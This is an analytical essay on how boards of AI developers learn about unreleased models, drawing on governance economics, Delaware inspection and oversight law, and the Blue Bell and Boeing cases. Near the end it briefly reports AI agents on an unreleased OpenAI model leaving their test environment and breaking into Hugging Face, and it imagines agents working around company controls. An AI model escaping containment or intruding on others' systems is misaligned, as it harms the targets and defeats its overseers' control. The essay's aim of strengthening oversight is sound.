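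The directors in the basic model want what shareholders want, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to put its mission first. Adams and Ferreira extend the model to boards with other aims and find that advice gets better as the directors' preferences move closer to the executive's. By the same logic, a chief executive would put less trust in advice from a board that cared much more about safety than she did, and would have less reason to keep that board informed.

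Directors have very little chance of discovering an unreleased AI system's abilities by themselves, so *c* in the model is close to 1. Adams and Ferreira prove that when *c* is high enough, shareholders always do best with a board friendly enough for the executive to confide in. This is sensible for shareholders who want a good return, but less reassuring for people outside the company whom a dangerous system might harm, because the directors may keep the executive's confidence only by rarely overruling her.

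Some European countries have one board to advise executives and another to supervise them. In Adams and Ferreira's model of this arrangement, the executive tells the advisory board everything because it has no power over her, but she tells the supervisory board only if she values control very little. They assume that the advisers do not pass on what they learn, since otherwise the two boards would in effect be one. An AI developer could set up an expert panel to advise its executives on research without its directors learning any more than they did before.

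### What directors ask for

Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be difficult to test how much executives share. Nobody outside a company can count the facts its board never heard. Minutes are the closest thing to a direct record, and for *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held shares, nine of them wholly state-owned. The minutes cover one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and record what each person said. Schwartz-Ziv sorted 2,459 decisions and updates by hand, noting whether the directors asked for more information and whether they voted with the chief executive.

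At the average company, directors asked for further information or a later update on 8 percent of the items they discussed. The share ranged from 1 percent to 21 percent across boards. Directors voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal in 2.5 percent of decisions, and in only 1 percent of those on business matters. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3 percent as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but in the body that figure is the share of votes that were not unanimous.) Boards had only one proposal to consider in 99 percent of decisions.

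In 63 percent of meetings, these boards asked for information, took some initiative or declined to follow the chief executive at least once. But they directed most of this effort at audits, contracts and staff pay, and strategy made up only about 1 percent of the items. When one company lost a major partner, the chief executive chose the replacement and told the directors afterwards. He asked them to approve only the legal paperwork, two meetings later.

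Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two large companies whose chief executives asked for approval of a costly early-retirement plan. Directors at both asked what it would cost. One chief executive gave a single total without explaining what it included, and his board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave a detailed breakdown, but his directors also wanted to know how the company would decide who could retire early and which professions it would hire from. They approved the plan only at the next meeting, after they had the answers. Retirement costs are much easier for directors to question than a figure for research speed, though, because most experienced directors have seen pension costs before.

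In the study's plainest example of withholding, a young chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at running daily operations. He regularly reported operating figures to the board until they got so bad that he stopped. After many months the directors agreed that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found a post elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach reconstructed these events partly from short interviews with directors. Because the board had been receiving regular figures, it could notice when they stopped. A board that has never received a regular measure of research speed would not have that warning.

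Minutes are limited evidence on withholding because they contain only what people said in the room. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could not see private conversations between directors and the chief executive, or tell how often directors received the information they had asked for. The low rate of opposition is also hard to interpret. Directors may have settled their objections before the vote, as seems to have happened on one board. When its directors wanted to cut the budget, the chief executive replied that this came close to a vote of no confidence, and they approved the budget he had proposed. Directors may also have agreed with most proposals because the proposals were good, or because they had heard only the arguments in favour.

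The directors in the sample also had weaker incentives than most. Government ministers appointed them, their reappointment did not depend on the company's performance, and the usual fee was $185 to $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors at private companies to be more active. They argue that their findings otherwise resemble those of interview studies at large public companies, which is some reason to think the pattern is not limited to Israel. They did not sort items by technical difficulty, so we cannot learn from the minutes whether directors ask fewer questions about subjects that only a few employees understand.

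### Outside directors at companies that are hard to understand

If outside directors lack information, companies with more of them might do worse when that information is hard to get. A simple comparison of companies cannot establish this. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach explain in a survey of research on boards that a board's make-up and its actions influence each other. For example, a company may add outside directors because it is already in trouble, and the new directors would then look like the cause of the trouble.

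Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided much of this problem by using a change in the law. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the audit committees of US public companies to consist entirely of independent directors, and stock exchanges added rules of their own. Some companies already complied, while others had to bring in outsiders. Duchin and colleagues found that performance improved after companies added outside directors where information about the company was easy to acquire, and worsened where it was hard to acquire.

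The published abstract gives no figures, so the ones here come from a rough 2007 draft and may differ from the final ones. The draft covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36 percent of them did not yet meet the audit committee rule. Duchin and colleagues used data on stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, to judge how hard it was to get information about a company. They counted information as hard to get if few analysts followed the company, if the forecasts were far off, or if the analysts disagreed with one another.

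| Effect of raising outside directors' share of the board by ten percentage points, 2000 to 2005 | Information cheap | Information expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | up 2.9 percentage points | down 3.9 percentage points |
| Tobin's Q (roughly, market value relative to the book value of assets) | up 19 percent | down 31 percent |
| Stock returns over the period | up 88 percentage points | down 69 percentage points |

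The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The average board had ten members, so raising the share of outsiders by ten percentage points means replacing one insider with one outsider, and a single seat seems unlikely to add 88 points to a company's stock return. When Duchin and colleagues repeated the analysis without using the change in the law, the gain in return on assets at companies that outsiders could easily learn about was only about a sixth as large. They also had to assume that failing to meet the rule in 2000 affected later performance only through the board, but companies that had kept insiders on their audit committees may have differed in other ways.

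Even if the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. Executives may have told the new directors less, as the friendly-boards model would predict. The directors may have been told plenty but not understood it. Or the new rules may have used up their time. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* suggests that independent directors may be more willing to question managers but have fewer chances to do so if they spend more time on committees that managers do not sit on. The explanations call for different remedies. Giving directors their own staff, as some people have proposed, would help if directors have trouble understanding the subject, but would help less if executives keep information from them.

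The analysts' forecasts are a poor guide to technical secrets because they show only how well outsiders can predict a company's earnings. An AI developer with steady subscription revenue might have predictable earnings while its research was accelerating unseen. Duchin and colleagues would then class it as a company where information is easy to get. Their measures of success are also financial, so a board that delayed a profitable but dangerous system would count as having hurt the company's performance.

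### What directors' share trades reveal

Ravina and Sapienza (2010) studied the profits that independent directors make when they trade shares in their own companies. Those profits suggest that the directors know more than their critics assume, because a director who regularly buys before the price rises probably knows something that other investors do not. This evidence does not depend on what anyone chose to write in the minutes or tell an interviewer.

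Using directors' trading profits to test what they know depends on that knowledge being worth money in the stock market. A director could profit from a sense that sales were going well without having heard anything about the laboratory. US law also forbids directors to trade on important information that the company has not disclosed, so law-abiding directors would be least likely to trade on the biggest secrets. The test cannot be used for a developer whose shares do not trade publicly, because there is no market price.

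## A director's legal right to company information

Directors can demand the company's own records and, if the executives refuse, ask a judge to order access. In Adams and Ferreira's model, directors lack this power, and the chief executive decides whether to tell them anything. The rules on access depend on where a company is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Delaware, as did more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, according to O'Hare.

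### The Delaware rule

Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine the company's "books and records, and other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to her position as a director. She does not have to show wrongdoing. If the company refuses, she can apply to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and the company must then prove that her purpose is improper. The court can decide the matter in a short proceeding about access alone and can attach conditions to its order.

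Shareholders have a weaker right to company records than directors do. A shareholder must make a sworn demand, describe the records she wants and usually prove that her purpose is proper. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025 because of concern that inspections had become too burdensome for companies, as Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide Stockholders Demanding Corporate Records What You Should Know* explains. Shareholders can now usually get only a fixed list of formal documents, such as minutes, annual accounts and the papers a board received for its decisions. That list does not limit directors, whose right under section 220(d) still covered "other corporate records" in July 2026. Troutman Pepper's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) already described a director's access as broader than a shareholder's, and the 2025 amendment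 widened the gap.

A director can ask for the research team's files on an unreleased model, including its test scores. A shareholder would normally see those scores only if executives had put them in the papers for a board decision.

Delaware judges have called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered in nature" since at least 2000. Sawyer, Elbaum and Croke still treated this as the law in their 2025 memo *Director Data Requests*, except where a director has a conflict or an improper purpose. They are partners at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and much of their memo is about limiting directors' requests, so they had little reason to exaggerate the right.

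### Kalisman and CBS

Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of the investment firm that was its largest common shareholder. In March 2013 his firm announced that it would nominate candidates for seven of the board's eight seats. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, describes what Kalisman said happened next. The other directors revived plans for a deal without telling him, and when he asked for information, he was told that no deal was under way. On Friday 29 March the company's lawyer emailed him notice of a board meeting the next day to approve a deal that would transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to investors controlled by another director. The lawyer attached eleven documents totalling 385 pages, and advisers sent another 77 pages the same day. On Saturday everyone but Kalisman voted for the deal.

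Kalisman sued and asked for the lawyers' communications about the deal. Morgans replied that it could withhold them from him under attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. The judge, Laster, rejected this argument for everything up to the Saturday meeting. He reasoned that all the directors are responsible for the company, so they are joint clients of its lawyers, and the company cannot choose which of them to inform. Morgans also feared that Kalisman would misuse the documents. Laster answered that this fear did not justify withholding them, because the company could sue Kalisman if he misused them. Concrete evidence that he planned to do so might have changed the result. In May the court blocked the deal because of inadequate notice and other procedural failures, according to Laster and Zeberkiewicz in *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors*.

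Laster was ruling on which documents Kalisman could have for his lawsuit, not on a claim under section 220(d), but other judges rely on Laster's account of directors' rights. The deal needed a board vote, so the company had to tell Kalisman about it eventually. An AI developer's directors might not have that advantage, because executives may not need any vote to start using a new model for the company's research.

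*In re CBS Corporation Litigation* (Bouchard, 2018) dealt with a board that had openly excluded some directors. The Redstone family's company, National Amusements, held about 80 percent of the votes at the broadcaster CBS but only about 10 percent of its economic value. In 2016 and 2018, National Amusements asked CBS to consider merging with Viacom, which it also controlled. Each time, the CBS board set up a special committee of independent directors to evaluate the idea. In May 2018 the committee rejected the merger and proposed issuing voting shares that would cut National Amusements to about 20 percent of the votes. The board agreed by 11 votes to 3, with Shari Redstone and two allied directors against.

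In the lawsuit that followed, the Redstone side asked for the CBS lawyers' communications with officers, directors and the committees. Bouchard refused access to the lawyers' work for the committees, because the Redstone directors knew that the board was discussing the merger without them. He granted access to the lawyers' other communications from September 2016 to mid-May 2018, because nothing suggested these directors knew that the lawyers had stopped acting for them on other subjects. He declined to rule in advance on the eleven years before that. He also allowed the directors to share what they received with National Amusements, because Redstone made its main decisions and he thought it unrealistic to expect her to set aside what she learned as a CBS director.

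Morgans lost its privilege over legal advice from the period when it was hiding the deal, while CBS kept much of its privilege because it had been open. A board that wants to withhold legal advice from a director therefore has to let her know, which at least warns her that something is going on.

### How a director can lose access

Laster listed three situations in which a company may withhold legal advice from a director, and Bouchard applied the same list:

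- the director agreed to the restriction beforehand;
- the board openly formed a special committee without her, and the lawyers advised that committee;
- her interests had come into conflict with the company's, and she could no longer reasonably think that the board's lawyers were acting for her too.

The company must prove when such a conflict began. The law firm WSGR advises boards to be careful with the wording that sets up a committee. That wording mattered in the CBS case. The board had ordered the company's staff and agents to cooperate with the committees, which helped persuade Bouchard that the work the company's regular lawyers did for the committees was confidential.

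Test scores and computing logs are not legal advice, so executives would struggle to withhold them from a director by claiming legal privilege. They could try to make test results privileged by having lawyers commission the tests, but a director would normally share in that privilege unless the board had openly excluded her.

An advance agreement to limit a director's access to information could do more damage at an AI developer. National Law Review treats such agreements as limiting access to company information in general, and suggests that investors consider requiring them before directors take their seats. A developer worried about theft might ask each new director to give up access to technical details of its models. Laster noted that the courts had not settled how far directors can contract out of their duties in this way, so it is unclear whether a judge would enforce such an agreement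 against a director investigating a safety problem.

A court can also refuse a director information because of her motives. In an earlier case that Laster cites, a director represented a shareholder that wanted to sell its shares, and his own pay depended on the price. The court found his purpose improper. A director who invests in a rival AI company would face a similar objection if she asked for details of training methods. The objection would be weaker if she asked only for safety results.

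The right ends when a director leaves the board. In *King v. DAG SPE Managing Member* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case of a former director who owned no shares and wanted records to investigate possible mismanagement during his time in office. Toner and McCauley would have faced the same obstacle if they had tried to use section 220(d) to check Altman's statements after they left OpenAI's board in November 2023.

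### A charity's directors and its company's records

OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group, which develops and sells the models. Under an October 2025 restructuring, the Foundation appoints and can replace the business's directors. Section 220, Delaware's law on inspecting corporate records, refers to nonstock corporations, the usual form of a Delaware charity. A Foundation director should therefore be able to inspect the Foundation's records, but the models' test scores belong to the business.

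Section 220 sets detailed conditions for shareholders to inspect a subsidiary's records, but its provisions on directors do not mention subsidiaries. A Foundation director therefore has a clear right to see whatever the business has sent to the Foundation, and a less certain claim to the business's other records. If she also sits on the business's board, as most Foundation directors did at the time of the restructuring, she can use her right as a director of the business instead.

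The Foundation might also get information through the directors it appoints. Laster wrote that a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as a director who acts as its representative on the board. The business's directors may not be the Foundation's representatives in that sense, because they also owe duties to the business. The Foundation could make its own demand as a shareholder, but since 2025 that would normally produce only formal records and the papers the business's board had already received for its decisions. To get more from a court, it would need clear and convincing evidence that the specific records were necessary. Its power to replace the business's directors is probably more useful than these rights to information, but one Foundation director cannot use that power alone.

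California gives directors of charities incorporated there a stronger right on paper. Section 6334 of the state's Corporations Code gives them an "absolute right" to inspect and copy all records at any reasonable time, without having to show a purpose. The OpenAI Foundation is based in California but incorporated in Delaware, so a court would probably apply Delaware's rule to its directors. Section 6334 also does not mention subsidiaries, although California's equivalent for business corporations does. Even the absolute right has exceptions. In *Tritek Telecom v. Superior Court* (2009), a California appeal court refused to give a director the files that his company's lawyers had prepared to defend it against his own lawsuit. He would probably have lost in Delaware too, because he and the company were openly in conflict.

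### Board observers

Section 220(d) covers only directors. A board observer, who may attend meetings and see papers but has no vote, is entitled only to what her contract with the company provides. The contract could give her every paper the directors get, or it could let executives withhold legal advice, trade secrets or anything they consider sensitive. If they withhold a document, the observer has to show that her contract covers it, whereas if they refuse a director, the company has to prove that her purpose is improper. The difference matters at OpenAI, where the 2025 restructuring made the chair of the safety committee a director of the Foundation but only an observer on the business's board.

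### One request, from letter to court order

Suppose an engineer tells a director of an AI developer that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, now run many of the company's experiments. On 1 March the director writes to the general counsel to ask for the scores of every unreleased model since 1 January on the company's tests of dangerous abilities and research skill. She also asks for the share of research computing that AI agents ran each month. She explains that she wants to check whether the company's safety measures still fit the systems its staff are using.

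That purpose is part of a director's job. She can ask for the full test results instead of a summary. Laster and Zeberkiewicz also count consulting officers and employees among a director's core rights, so she has good grounds to ask to speak to the people who ran the tests. The share of computing is harder to get, because a right to examine records does not oblige anyone to calculate a percentage. She should also ask for the computing clusters' logs.

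The logs could be ambiguous about how much of the research agents did. Suppose the company used 10 million chip-hours on research in February, with 3 million under accounts that only agents use, 5 million under accounts that only people use, and 2 million under shared accounts. The agents' share would be between 30 and 50 percent. An executive who reports 30 percent has given a true figure for the agents' own accounts, but may have left out up to two-fifths of the agents' work. The director could not tell from either figure how much faster the research is going.

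Executives can delay a director's request without refusing it. The general counsel might ask what counts as an unreleased model, because one training run can produce dozens of intermediate versions. He might offer a presentation at the April board meeting, or invite her to read the results on a company laptop without making copies. Some of these precautions would be reasonable, because detailed test results could help an outsider misuse a model, and a director's personal email is a poor place to keep them. She should probably accept the laptop and turn down the presentation, because the executives would choose what the presentation includes.

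If executives refuse a director's request outright, getting the documents through court can take months. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, resigned as chair in July 2018 after *Forbes* reported that he had used a racial slur, but he stayed on as a director. On 18 July he demanded seventeen categories of documents, mostly about how the board and its lawyers had dealt with him. The company rejected most of the demand a week later. The two sides settled thirteen categories and went to a one-day trial over the other four on 1 October, at which the company called no witnesses to show that his purpose was improper. Bouchard (2019), in *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc*, granted him access, with limits, on 15 January 2019, 181 days after the demand.

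At the same speed, the AI developer's director would get her order on 29 August. The model might already be on sale by then, since GPT-4 was in internal use for only about that long before its release. The court can move much faster. Laster ruled on Kalisman's motion two days after he filed it, but that was in an urgent lawsuit already under way. Asking for a few specific files would improve her chances of a quick result. Executives also know that most directors would hesitate to sue a company they help to run.

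A judge could order the company to produce the scores and logs, allow her to copy them and restrict who else may read them. Laster's confidentiality order included a category of documents that only Kalisman's side could see. A judge's order might also cover messages on executives' own phones if they had discussed the results there. In Schnatter's case, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation*, Bouchard's order covered directors' personal email accounts, devices and text messages. The court may grant other relief that it thinks just, but section 220(d) gives directors a right to examine records, so she can't count on the court ordering the company to run a new test.

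### Knowing what to ask for

Section 220(d) is little help to a director who has never heard of a model, or whose company never tested it. The hypothetical director had a reason to write her letter only because an engineer had tipped her off. Toner could ask for proof of the three GPT-4 approvals because Altman had mentioned them. Records can also disappear, as Sutskever intended his emailed memo to do.

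Executives may have no legal duty to inform the board. O'Hare points out that Delaware's corporation statute does not require officers to do so, and that the courts have not made clear whether officers' general duties to the company require it.

A standing request solves part of the problem. The board could vote once to require executives to report every quarter on all models in internal use and their test scores, the share of research computing that agents ran, and a list of untested models. Directors would then hear about a model without needing to know its name. Staff would have to create the record, and an executive who left out a model would be disobeying an instruction. Directors would also notice if a report didn't arrive, as with the missing operating figures in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study. They have their own legal reason to make such a request, because under Delaware law they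 are expected to try to set up a reporting system.

O'Hare proposes a broader version, a bylaw (an internal company rule) that would require the chief executive and chief financial officer to tell the board promptly everything it needs to manage the company. At an AI developer, the bylaw should also cover the chief scientist. But "everything it needs" leaves a lot to judgement, and an executive could honestly think that the board did not need to know about an unmeasured speed-up in research. A list of required figures would be harder to evade, though it would cover less.

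A standing request needs a board majority, whereas any single director can use section 220(d). Three of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023 were executives, so a majority would have needed at least one executive's vote. Executives would also produce the figures, and a measure may become useless within a year if researchers change how they use AI. The two rights work better together, because a director who doubts a quarterly figure can use section 220(d) to demand the logs behind it, and she will already know which logs to ask for.

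Many executives would object that detailed requests from directors turn oversight into management. Laster and Zeberkiewicz write that "one person's monitoring is another's harassment." Sawyer and colleagues accept that directors may ask for detailed data, but warn that management may see them as too involved in daily operations to oversee them independently. They recommend sending requests through a single contact, such as the general counsel, and telling management about concerns in advance so that it can research them. If a director keeps making unproductive requests, they suggest that the chair might coach her.

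This complaint is fair when a director wants the logs of every experiment each week, because researchers would lose time answering her and she would soon be second-guessing their choices. It is much less persuasive when she wants a few figures every quarter. Sending requests through a single contact saves work when the executives are honest, but if the director suspects one of them, it also warns him and may let him influence the answer. OpenAI's outside directors kept their dealings with Sutskever secret to avoid warning Altman. Sawyer and colleagues also suggest sharing the answers to directors' requests with the full board or the relevant committee. OpenAI's full board in 2023 included Altman and Brockman, so they would have received the answers.

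## Blue Bell, Boeing and the duty to set up a reporting system

A director can choose whether to use her right to inspect records, but Delaware law requires the whole board to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting important information to it. Directors also must not ignore warnings they receive through that system. Shareholders can sue directors who fail in either duty. If these duties extend to unreleased AI systems, a board that never asks about them takes a legal risk as well as a practical one.

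### From Caremark to Stone v. Ritter

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), Delaware's highest court held that directors with no grounds for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing by employees. The Court of Chancery read this narrowly in 1996, when it approved the settlement of a lawsuit against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company accused of paying illegally for patient referrals. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors could not be reasonably informed without making sure the company had reporting systems that would give managers and the board timely, accurate information about its legal compliance and business performance. He added that directors need not know every detail of the company's operations.

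The state's highest court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reprints. Directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls;
- they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The court treated a knowing failure as disloyalty to the company, and a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

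*Stone* shows how little can satisfy the duty. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. Two fraudsters had used one of its Tennessee branches to hold money from more than forty investors in a fictitious plan to build clinics abroad. In 2000, at least one employee suspected illegal activity, but the bank didn't file its reports in time. Federal regulators later called the bank's reporting to management on such matters "materially deficient".

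The trial judge accepted that information had not reached the board because AmSouth's controls were ineffective. The directors still won, because the court judged them on their effort to build a reporting system and found that effort genuine. A compliance officer had given them a presentation every year, a department of nineteen people worked on money laundering, and a board committee reviewed the programme each quarter. The shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. The information seems to have been lost low in the company, where somebody noticed a problem and did not report it to anyone more senior.

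### Blue Bell's listeria tests

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had annual revenue of about $850 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards*. In early 2015 its ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). It also needed rescue financing that greatly diluted existing shareholders' stakes, Mondaq reported.

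VanHofwegen writes in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case summary for law students, that managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, obtained company records and found that the board minutes for that year never mentioned the reports. He sued the directors. The Court of Chancery dismissed his claim, but Atkins and Lockwood (2019) explain in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* that the higher court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2019.

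Blue Bell argued that it had followed food-safety regulations, given staff safety manuals and had its plants inspected. Chief Justice Leo Strine answered that these were the managers' actions and did not show that the directors had tried to keep themselves informed. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject and no rule requiring managers to report test results. Managers had told the directors some good news about food safety, but not the bad. Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) concludes that a board may breach its duty if it leaves compliance entirely to management.

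Blue Bell's executives received the listeria test results but left them out of what they gave the board. The company had at least run the tests, and a director who saw ten positive results would have known what to ask. A positive listeria test is easy to understand, while evidence that AI research has sped up is rarely as clear.

The court had to assume that Marchand's allegations were true, because it was deciding only whether his lawsuit could continue. It also inferred from the minutes that the directors had not discussed the tests, although they might have done so without recording it. Boards therefore have a reason to record every safety discussion in their minutes, which may or may not improve the discussions.

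### Boeing's reports to its board

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) allowed the central claims against the directors to continue. The judge, Morgan Zurn, again had to accept the shareholders' account at that stage. According to that account, Boeing's board had given no committee direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and the risks its audit committee dealt with were mostly financial. The board did not discuss safety regularly or require managers to report on it. Managers decided when to raise the subject and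 what to include, and their reports tended to be favourable or to concern business strategy. Boeing had ways for employees to raise safety concerns, but none of them led to the board.

Boeing's executives left warnings out of their reports, as Blue Bell's had. According to the opinion, they also assured the directors after the first crash that the aircraft was safe. If they had good reason to doubt this, information was also lost at the last step, where executives misstate a fact to the board. They may have believed what they said, since engineers were still investigating the accident. A board with its own source of safety information would have been better able to judge the assurance.

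The shareholders also accused the directors of ignoring a warning they had received. The whole board knew about the Lion Air crash but treated it largely as a problem for Boeing's reputation and put off its own investigation. Zurn thought this could also be a breach of duty. She inferred from the directors' own statements that they knew they should have been overseeing safety. Shareholders must show such knowledge, but they seldom can.

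The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported. Zurn's ruling came almost three years after the first crash, and the Marchand ruling came more than four years after the outbreak. Both lawsuits followed deaths that were public knowledge, whereas internal acceleration might never prompt a lawsuit.

### What executives must pass on, and when directors may believe them

O'Hare wrote that courts had not made clear whether officers must keep the board informed, but a later ruling partly settles the question. Shareholders of McDonald's accused David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. In January 2023 Laster, the judge in Kalisman's case, ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Officers must try in good faith to gather information about the area they manage, which for the chief executive is the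 whole company, and must report red flags upward.

Under this ruling, an AI developer's chief scientist could not knowingly withhold strong evidence that an unreleased model was dangerous. Telling the chief executive might be enough, though, and the evidence could then stop with management, as Blue Bell's test results did. The chief executive would have a duty to pass it to the board, but a court would find a breach only if the executive had acted in bad faith. An executive who honestly thought the evidence too weak to report would probably not have breached the duty. The duty is also hard to enforce, because the claim belongs to the company, and the board, which normally decides whether to sue, may not know that anything was withheld.

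Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on what officers and employees report to them. The Court of Chancery applied it in a 2009 case about Citigroup, whose shareholders blamed the directors for misleading financial disclosures before the bank's mortgage losses. The shareholders argued that the audit committee's members, as financial experts, should have known the disclosures were misleading. The judge, William Chandler, answered that even expert directors may rely in good faith on the staff who prepare the accounts. An AI researcher on a developer's board could presumably make the same argument about a capability report.

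The protection is sensible because part-time directors could not supervise a large company if they had to check every figure, and few people would take the job if they had to pay for other people's mistakes. Allen gave similar reasons in *Caremark* for making directors' liability hard to prove, and added that the standard would still encourage them to act in good faith.

The duty gives directors little legal reason to test what they hear, however. Suppose the chief scientist reports that research projects are 1.7 times as fast, without mentioning that some of the tasks are five times as fast. A director who accepts the report is relying on an officer in that officer's own field, while one who asks for the logs and finds the larger figure may have a warning that she cannot safely ignore. This should not stop a conscientious director from asking, but a cautious lawyer might prefer a board that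 requests regular reports and does not examine the evidence behind them.

A director cannot rely in good faith on an officer's report they know is false, and they have a weaker claim to good faith if they have caught the officer in an earlier falsehood. If Hagey's account of the GPT-4 enhancements is right, Toner would have had trouble claiming that she could simply trust Altman's next statement about a safety review.

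### Whether the duty covers internal AI systems

No known Delaware decision applies the oversight duty to an AI developer's internal systems, so how the duty would apply must be inferred from cases about other industries.

Safety is at least as central to an AI developer as it was to Blue Bell or Boeing. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell the public that their technology could be very dangerous, so their directors could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. A staff safety team would not by itself satisfy the duty, because Blue Bell also had people working on food safety. OpenAI's old Deployment Safety Board would have done little to satisfy it if the board was not required to report to the directors.

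Directors of private companies owe the duty too, as Foley & Lardner emphasise. A Delaware corporation cannot use its charter to remove it. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that corporations can change directors' duties only where a statute allows it, whereas limited liability companies have wide freedom to drop them. An AI developer's legal form can therefore determine whether its leaders owe this duty.

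Allen's standard is that boards should have enough information to judge business performance as well as legal compliance. An AI developer's performance depends heavily on the speed of its research, so it would be odd for directors to receive detailed quarterly sales figures but nothing about whether the company's own systems were starting to do that research.

The case for making directors pay damages for lacking that information is much weaker than the case for expecting them to have it. Successful claims have mostly involved a breach of law, or a danger that the law already regulated. Food regulators inspected Blue Bell's plants, and aviation regulators had to certify Boeing's aircraft. But no agency certifies an AI model before its developer uses it for research, and it isn't illegal to use the model to finish an experiment sooner.

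In the Citigroup case, shareholders claimed that directors had failed to oversee the bank's exposure of about $55 billion to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. They listed years of warnings, including a newspaper column about a housing bubble and the bankruptcies of several lenders. Chancellor Chandler dismissed these claims. He distinguished employees' misconduct from business risk, and thought judges should be very reluctant to punish directors for failing to oversee business risk. A decision to let AI agents run more experiments looks like an ordinary business decision, at least until it leads to something unlawful.

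He also treated the shareholders' red flags as signs of a worsening market, not as evidence that the directors knew Citigroup's own disclosures were false. General warnings that AI might soon improve itself would have the same weakness. A shareholder would need something specific, such as a memo to the board about the company's agents beginning to work around its controls.

A company's own promises may not help the shareholder either. Chandler wrote that a committee's charter, the document setting out its tasks, does not set the standard for directors' personal liability. If a developer promised to tell its board about every large jump in internal capabilities and then failed to, the broken promise might be useful evidence, but it would not prove that the directors had acted in bad faith.

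Shareholders may also welcome what the board failed to notice. In these cases they sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses, but faster research might make the company more valuable, leaving no loss to recover until something went wrong. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. However, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that balance. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and state attorneys general are the main outside enforcers of its directors' duties.

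The duty is easiest to apply when an internal system does something that would be illegal if a person did it. Breaking into another company's computers is normally a crime, and unreleased models have already broken into Hugging Face's. It is unclear who is legally responsible when an AI agent acts without instructions, but directors who know about such an attack have a specific warning about their own company's systems. If they asked for no information afterwards, they would closely resemble Boeing's directors after the Lion Air crash.

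Under current case law, directors of an AI developer probably need some way to hear about serious dangers from its systems, including unreleased ones, but probably not a measure of how much those systems speed up research. Even if a court did require that measure, a modest reporting system would satisfy it. AmSouth's directors, for example, heard from their compliance officer once a year, and an internal model could be introduced and retired between two such presentations.

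### How a reporting law could change this

A law requiring developers to report on their internal systems would bring oversight of those systems closer to the legal compliance that courts already expect boards to oversee. Running the research faster would remain legal, but failing to file an accurate report about it could be an offence. AmSouth, for example, was fined for failing to report an investment fraud it had reason to suspect, although its employees did not run the fraud.

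California already requires large AI developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A board that never tried to find out whether its company complied would be more exposed to a lawsuit than one that never asked about research speed. To write the summaries, executives would also have to gather some information, and directors could ask for whatever was sent to the state.

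How much this would help directors learn about internal acceleration depends on what the law requires. A company might assess whether its model could help somebody build a biological weapon without measuring how much time the model saves its researchers. Its directors could then have a sound system for legal compliance and still know nothing about the speed-up. If the law required figures on research speed, the company would have to produce them, and directors would have a legal reason to ask how it arrived at them.

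## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, OpenAI has had the kind of safety committee that Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a small group of directors who oversee safety and can delay a model's release. In July 2026, AI agents that ran mostly on an unreleased OpenAI model left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later published an account, with dates, of the warning signs its staff had seen, so outsiders can partly trace how far up the company those signs were reported.

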